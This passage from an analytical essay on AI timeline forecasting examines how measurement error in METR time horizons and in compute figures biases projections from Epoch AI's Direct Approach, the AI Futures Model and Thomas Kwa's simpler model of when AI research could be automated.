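Measurement error and a slowdown in compute growth amplify each other's effect on the forecast date. The projection in the two-point example relies on the ratio of past horizon growth to past compute growth, and correcting the later horizon lowers that ratio by 12%. If compute growth then halves, the correction moves the ten-doubling target from 86 to 103 months away, a delay of 17 months. Without the slowdown, the correction would delay the target by nearly nine months.

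It is unclear whether a slowdown has begun. Bogaart and colleagues report that the AI computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. They found some evidence of further slowing, but it wasn't statistically significant. If training compute also grew only 2.5-fold a year, the corrected 3.2 OOM in the first example would take 8 years instead of 4.7, and the uncorrected forecast would be two years too late.

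### Random draws in the Direct Approach

Many timeline models represent uncertain inputs by drawing them at random. In the Direct Approach, a forecasting model from 2023, Epoch AI estimated when developers could train transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world as much as the industrial revolution did. Each simulation has three steps:

1. It uses the Chinchilla scaling law to estimate the compute needed for a model whose scientific writing a human judge could hardly tell from an expert's.
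2. It projects spending, hardware and training methods forward to get each year's effective compute, which counts better methods as if they were extra compute.
3. It records the first year in which effective compute exceeds the requirement.

This happened by 2025 in a tenth of the simulations, by 2029 in half and by 2084 in nine-tenths. Much of the spread comes from judgement. For example, a poll of Epoch AI staff produced the 80% range for how much text the judge needs, which runs from 2,000 to 222,000 tokens.

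The simulations don't correct any input for predictor error. This has little effect on the scaling law, because DeepMind had accurate figures for its models' sizes and compute. It matters more for progress in training methods, where Epoch AI used a central estimate of 0.4 OOM a year based on computer vision research. This kind of estimate is too high if noise in the compute figures lowered the compute slope used to calculate it. The compute requirement comes from a separate dataset, so nothing offsets the error.

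Suppose developers need another 5 orders of magnitude (OOM) of effective compute, and physical compute grows by 0.7 OOM a year. Methods add another 0.3 OOM a year, but an analyst estimates that they add 0.4. The analyst would then forecast 4.5 years instead of 5. Drawing the rate of improvement in methods from a range around 0.4 widens the distribution of dates but still centres it near 4.5 years.

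Drawing parameters at random can also overstate uncertainty. Epoch AI gives the two scaling exponents a standard deviation of 0.05 and lists separate distributions for the coefficients. In a real fit, errors in an exponent and its coefficient largely offset each other, so the curve stays close to the data. If the draws are independent, as Epoch's description suggests, a 0.05 shift in the data exponent changes the data term more than threefold at 100 billion tokens, where DeepMind had measurements.

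One of the published inputs is also probably wrong. Epoch AI lists the model-size coefficient as 306, with a standard deviation of 25, but DeepMind's value was 406. The gap is four standard deviations, so the stated uncertainty would be too narrow to account for the error.

### Measured inputs in the AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Model, from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, also simulates many possible futures. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), its original version extrapolated METR's time horizons to estimate when an Automated Coder, an AI that could replace a company's entire coding staff, would arrive. It adjusted the trend for changes in compute, for AI's contribution to research and for doublings that get easier as horizons grow. Some of the parameters are based on data, and the rest are intuitive guesses.

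Eli Lifland, one of the model's makers, manually moved the median from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly because of possible mistakes in the model and shortages of data. This is the closest thing to an allowance for unknown bias. If noisy task lengths make the starting trend too steep, random draws around it leave the whole distribution too early, and only a manual adjustment like this could compensate.

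A small change in a trend's doubling time can move a forecast date by more than a year. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) shortened the present doubling time in Daniel Kokotajlo's version of the forecast from 5.5 months to 4, and his median date for the Automated Coder milestone moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. Ten doublings take 15 months less at the new rate, so the shorter doubling time could account for most of the change. The update also added newly measured models, including Opus 4.6, whose time horizon METR's correction had reduced the most.

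In August 2026 the AI Futures Project added company revenue and coding uplift as alternatives to time horizons. Coding uplift is the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. A simple version of the uplift method assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo used a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. Uplift minus one then has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months.

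The current uplift is hard to measure. An April survey of Anthropic employees gave an average of 4, which would shorten the wait to 13 months. A METR study found 1.04 to 1.2, though METR thought selection effects had biased the result downwards. Starting from 1.2 would lengthen the wait to 33 months.

The doubling time is also sensitive to the earlier figure used. One estimate of 3.5 months comes from comparing the April average with the median answer of 1.25 in an earlier survey of heavy users of Anthropic's coding tool. If the comparable earlier figure was 1.5, the doubling time would be 4.9 months.

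All three methods gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo took as a reason for slightly more confidence. But the methods are not like independent measurements of compute, because the same forecasters chose the parameters for all three. The forecasters tried to choose the parameters before looking at the results, but acknowledged that their existing views might still have subconsciously biased them.

The November forecast relied heavily on a single measurement. METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, but would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, converted this into a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI. They kept only the simulations that matched that figure, which gave a median of February 2027 for an AI that could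 replace all human AI researchers. After weighing this result against other methods, they all expected such an AI sometime in 2027.

The 1.7 figure is about 80% of a twofold acceleration on a log scale, since 2^0.8 is 1.74. Applying the same share to METR's range gives 1.2 to 2.4. Even in the model's most aggressive version, an acceleration of 1.7 or more by November had less than a 4% chance. When a noisy measurement is that surprising, the best estimate of the true value usually lies between the measurement and the earlier expectation. Selecting simulations that match 1.7 omits this adjustment toward the earlier expectation.

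Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, argues that extra compute for experiments probably also explains part of the speed-up. If AI accounted for half of the speed-up instead of 80%, the AI-driven acceleration would be about 1.4.

Allowing for uncertain parameters made less difference. In a simpler extrapolation by Lifland and colleagues, doing so changed the date by only two months, between July and September 2027.

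### Does the choice of model matter more?

Measurement error may well shift forecast dates much less than the choice of model does. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), Thomas Kwa points out that one of the AI Futures Model's 33 parameters could by itself move the forecast date for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. The parameter sets whether successive doublings of the time horizon get easier, and Kwa doubts that time horizons are defined well enough to determine it. Better modelling of AI's contribution to research also moved the AI Futures forecasts by three to five years, more than new data did.

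Kwa's own eight-parameter model doesn't use time horizons, but it still depends on uncertain measurements. Kwa says the two main uncertainties are how to measure progress in training methods and how the share of real tasks AI can automate relates to effective compute. Errors in compute figures can greatly distort estimates of progress in training methods.

Measurement error can also change which curve seems to fit best. Suppose the true horizon doubles every 4.9 months for two years, and noise lengthens only the final measurement, by as much as METR estimated for Opus 4.6. With one more measurement halfway through, the doubling time appears to fall from 4.9 months in the first year to 3.9 in the second. A quadratic curve fits these three points exactly and reaches a target ten doublings above the final measurement in 29 months, but the true wait is 52 months. The quadratic forecast is almost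 two years too early, compared with nearly nine months for a straight-line forecast with the same error.

But noise in task lengths does not seem to explain all of the apparent acceleration. In a reply to Moss, the data science student Korenblit accounted for uncertainty in human completion times and fitted a trend with one bend, which fell in early 2024. When Korenblit combined this trend with a straight one, the bent trend received 64% of the weight, though the two fitted almost equally well. The results changed little when Korenblit assumed larger errors in the guessed task lengths.

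METR's correction mainly shortens the horizons of models released from November 2025, starting with Opus 4.5, so this noise is unlikely to have created a bend in early 2024. It could still have exaggerated the acceleration since then, which has the most influence on an accelerating forecast. A forecaster should therefore correct the horizons before choosing between curves, because correcting only the slope of a curve already chosen cannot affect the choice.
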